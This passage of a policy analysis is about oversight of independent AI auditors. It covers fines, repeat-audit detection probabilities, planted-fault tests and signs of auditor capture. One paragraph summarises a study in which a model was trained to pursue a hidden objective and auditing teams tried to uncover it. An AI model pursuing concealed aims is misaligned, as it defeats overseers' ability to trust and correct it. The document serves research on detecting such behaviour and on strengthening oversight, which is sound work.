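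Scholl cites the fine on FTX's auditor, Prager Metis, as an example of a light penalty. According to the SEC (2024), the firm falsely claimed in two audit reports that it had followed professional standards, and it failed to understand the danger in FTX's relationship with Alameda, a hedge fund that FTX's chief executive controlled. FTX defrauded investors of billions of dollars, while Prager Metis paid $745,000 without admitting or denying the allegations.

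CFO Brew's *SEC settlement airs dirty laundry of former FTX auditor Prager Metis* (2024) reports that Prager Metis ranked 59th among American accounting firms. The market could have managed without it, so a shortage of auditors does not explain the firm's small fine very well. The SEC accused the firm of negligence, not of joining in the fraud, and settlements are often smaller than what a court might order. The case shows that fines can be trivial even when officials could punish a firm severely without causing a shortage of auditors. Officials would probably be more lenient still if they had only three auditors to choose from.

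The other terms of the settlement are more useful as a model. Prager Metis had to limit new audit clients and let an outside consultant examine its methods. An AI regulator could likewise stop a weak IVO from taking on new clients while letting it keep serving existing ones. It could also remove the person who led a bad assessment, or move the IVO's staff and files to a competitor. To make revocation a credible threat, the government would need a backup, such as a public testing institute that could take over an assessment for six months.

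Prager Metis put indemnity clauses, under which the client agrees to cover certain losses the auditor may suffer, in its contracts for more than 200 audits and other reviews. The SEC treated this as a breach of independence in a separate case that brought the firm's total payments to $1.95 million. An IVO's immunity under the FRONTIER Act would come from Congress, so at least the IVO would not owe the developer for it.

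### How often to repeat an audit

If the overseer repeats a share s of audits, and a repeat finds a hidden fault with probability d, an auditor that hides a fault in each of n audits is exposed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − sd)ⁿ.

Suppose the overseer repeats a fifth of audits and a repeat finds the fault 60% of the time. The chance of exposure is then 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% for one faulty audit and 1 − 0.88⁶ ≈ 54% over six.

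| Share repeated | Chance that a repeat finds the fault | Exposure after one audit | Exposure after six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 31% |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 54% |
| 20% | 90% | 18% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 88% |

An auditor in Illinois could hide one developer's faults in six yearly audits, from 2028 to 2033, and still have a 46% chance of escaping detection. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports would shorten this period from six years to three.

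A 12% chance of exposure is also not enough by itself to deter most auditors. In the earlier example of an auditor that the developer could easily drop, a 5% chance was enough only if the auditor had more than $100 million to lose. A 12% chance lowers this to about $42 million, still far more than a small nonprofit has to lose. Repeats work much better when someone other than the developer chooses the auditor. If the developer can rarely drop the auditor, the amount it must have to lose falls to about $4.2 million.

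The overseer can also spread its checks across more audits. In Gujarat, engineers repeated a fifth of the readings rather than a fifth of the audits in full. The chance of finding a single hidden fault is 12% either way. But if an auditor hides three faults in different parts of its work, repeating a random fifth of every audit has a 32% chance of finding at least one, compared with 19% for repeating a fifth of the audits in full. The drawback is that developers would have to admit a second team for every audit.

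The quality of a repeat audit depends on the auditor's access, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the second auditor should see everything the first one saw. When the Commerce Department demands an extra assessment, the FRONTIER Act does not expressly require a different IVO to do it, or stop the developer from choosing one it likes. The department could fix both problems in its regulations.

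Overseers can also test auditors by planting faults for them to find. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a dangerous hip implant and found that at least one European certifier was ready to approve it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained an AI model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Such exercises would help an overseer estimate the 60% instead of assuming it. But they measure an auditor's skill, and a skilled auditor may still keep quiet about what it finds at a paying client.

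### What counts as proof of capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that scholars often declared capture on thin evidence. By their standard, an accuser must set out what the public interest required, show that decisions moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and helped to bring it about.

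For an AI auditor, an investigator could apply the standard as follows:

1. Write down what a good auditor should have concluded, using rules published before the audit.
2. Compare this with what the auditor reported across many audits, preferably with repeats by someone else.
3. Look for something the developer did to change the findings, such as offering a job or threatening to withdraw access, and check whether the findings changed afterwards.
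4. Test other explanations, including incompetence, lack of money and honest disagreement.

The first step is fairly easy for a compliance audit, because the developer's own rules are the benchmark, but much harder for an adequacy assessment. The third step often depends on private messages, so an investigator without the power to demand documents may never complete it.

The fourth step matters because favourable treatment can be innocent. Carpenter showed in a 2004 model of drug approval that a regulator with no sympathy for large, established companies may still approve their products faster, because it knows more about them. An auditor might likewise clear a familiar developer sooner than a newcomer.

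Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the overseer than without it, from strong capture, where it is not. A weakly captured auditor is worth repairing because it still finds many faults. When capture is strong, the auditor mostly produces false reassurance, and customers might be more careful without it.

### Signs to look for

Each of these signs is a reason to collect more data, since an overseer can act on weaker evidence when the only consequence is a closer look.

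| Sign | Innocent explanation | Data needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Results cluster just inside a limit | The developer improved the model until it passed | Repeat measurements and a log of every test run |
| Auditors lose contracts after bad findings | Price, planned rotation or a need for other skills | Dates and reasons for every change, and the next auditor's findings |
| Most income comes from one source | The auditor is new, or few others pay for this work | Several years' accounts, and its findings at other clients |
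| Staff move to the developer | Few people have the skills | Dates of job talks and moves, matched to each person's findings |
| Repeats find faults that first audits missed | The work is hard, or the model has changed | Both teams' working papers on the same version of the model |

If a developer stopped improving its model as soon as it passed, repeat measurements should also cluster near the limit. If only the first auditor's measurements cluster there, someone probably adjusted them. The log of test runs is necessary because an auditor can get a false pass without changing any numbers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 6% of the time and the limit is five in 100 questions. One run of 100 questions has about a 44% chance of a pass. If the auditor runs the test three times and reports the best result, the chance is over 80%.

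Lost contracts are hard to interpret because there are so few of them. Suppose auditors lost the client after four of ten critical reports but only one of ten clean ones. If developers paid no attention to the findings, a difference at least that large in the same direction would still arise by chance about 15% of the time. An investigator would need to ask why each contract ended and whether the replacement auditor dropped the criticism.

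As a rough guide to income dependence, the international ethics code for accountants requires extra precautions when a firm gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years running. Almost any auditor specialising in frontier AI would exceed that threshold because there are so few developers. The overseer would learn more by checking whether repeat audits find more missed faults at the auditor's largest client than at its other clients.

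The overseer learns most from staff moves when it can compare colleagues' findings. If an assessor's findings became milder in the months before she joined the developer, while her teammates' findings on the same systems did not, the prospect of the job is a plausible cause. A cooling-off period would delay such moves, but the overseer would still need the dates of staff moves to know whether it was working.

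Gaps between first audits and repeats are the most direct sign, but honest auditors also miss things. Suppose 10% of auditors conceal serious faults, and the other 90% are honest but miss such a fault 30% of the time. When a repeat finds a serious fault that the first audit did not report, the chance that the first auditor concealed it is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 27%.

After a second such gap for the same auditor, the chance rises to about 55%, and after a third to about 80%. These figures assume that honest mistakes are independent of each other. An honest auditor could have three gaps if its method always overlooks the same kind of fault, and its working papers should show this. The overseer could therefore read the working papers after one gap, repeat all the auditor's recent work after two, and revoke the license only if it finds concealment or the auditor cannot correct its methods.

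Little of this information is public now. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO, Congress's audit office, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. GAO could publish figures on repeats, lost contracts and staff moves in the same report if Congress required IVOs to hand over the records.
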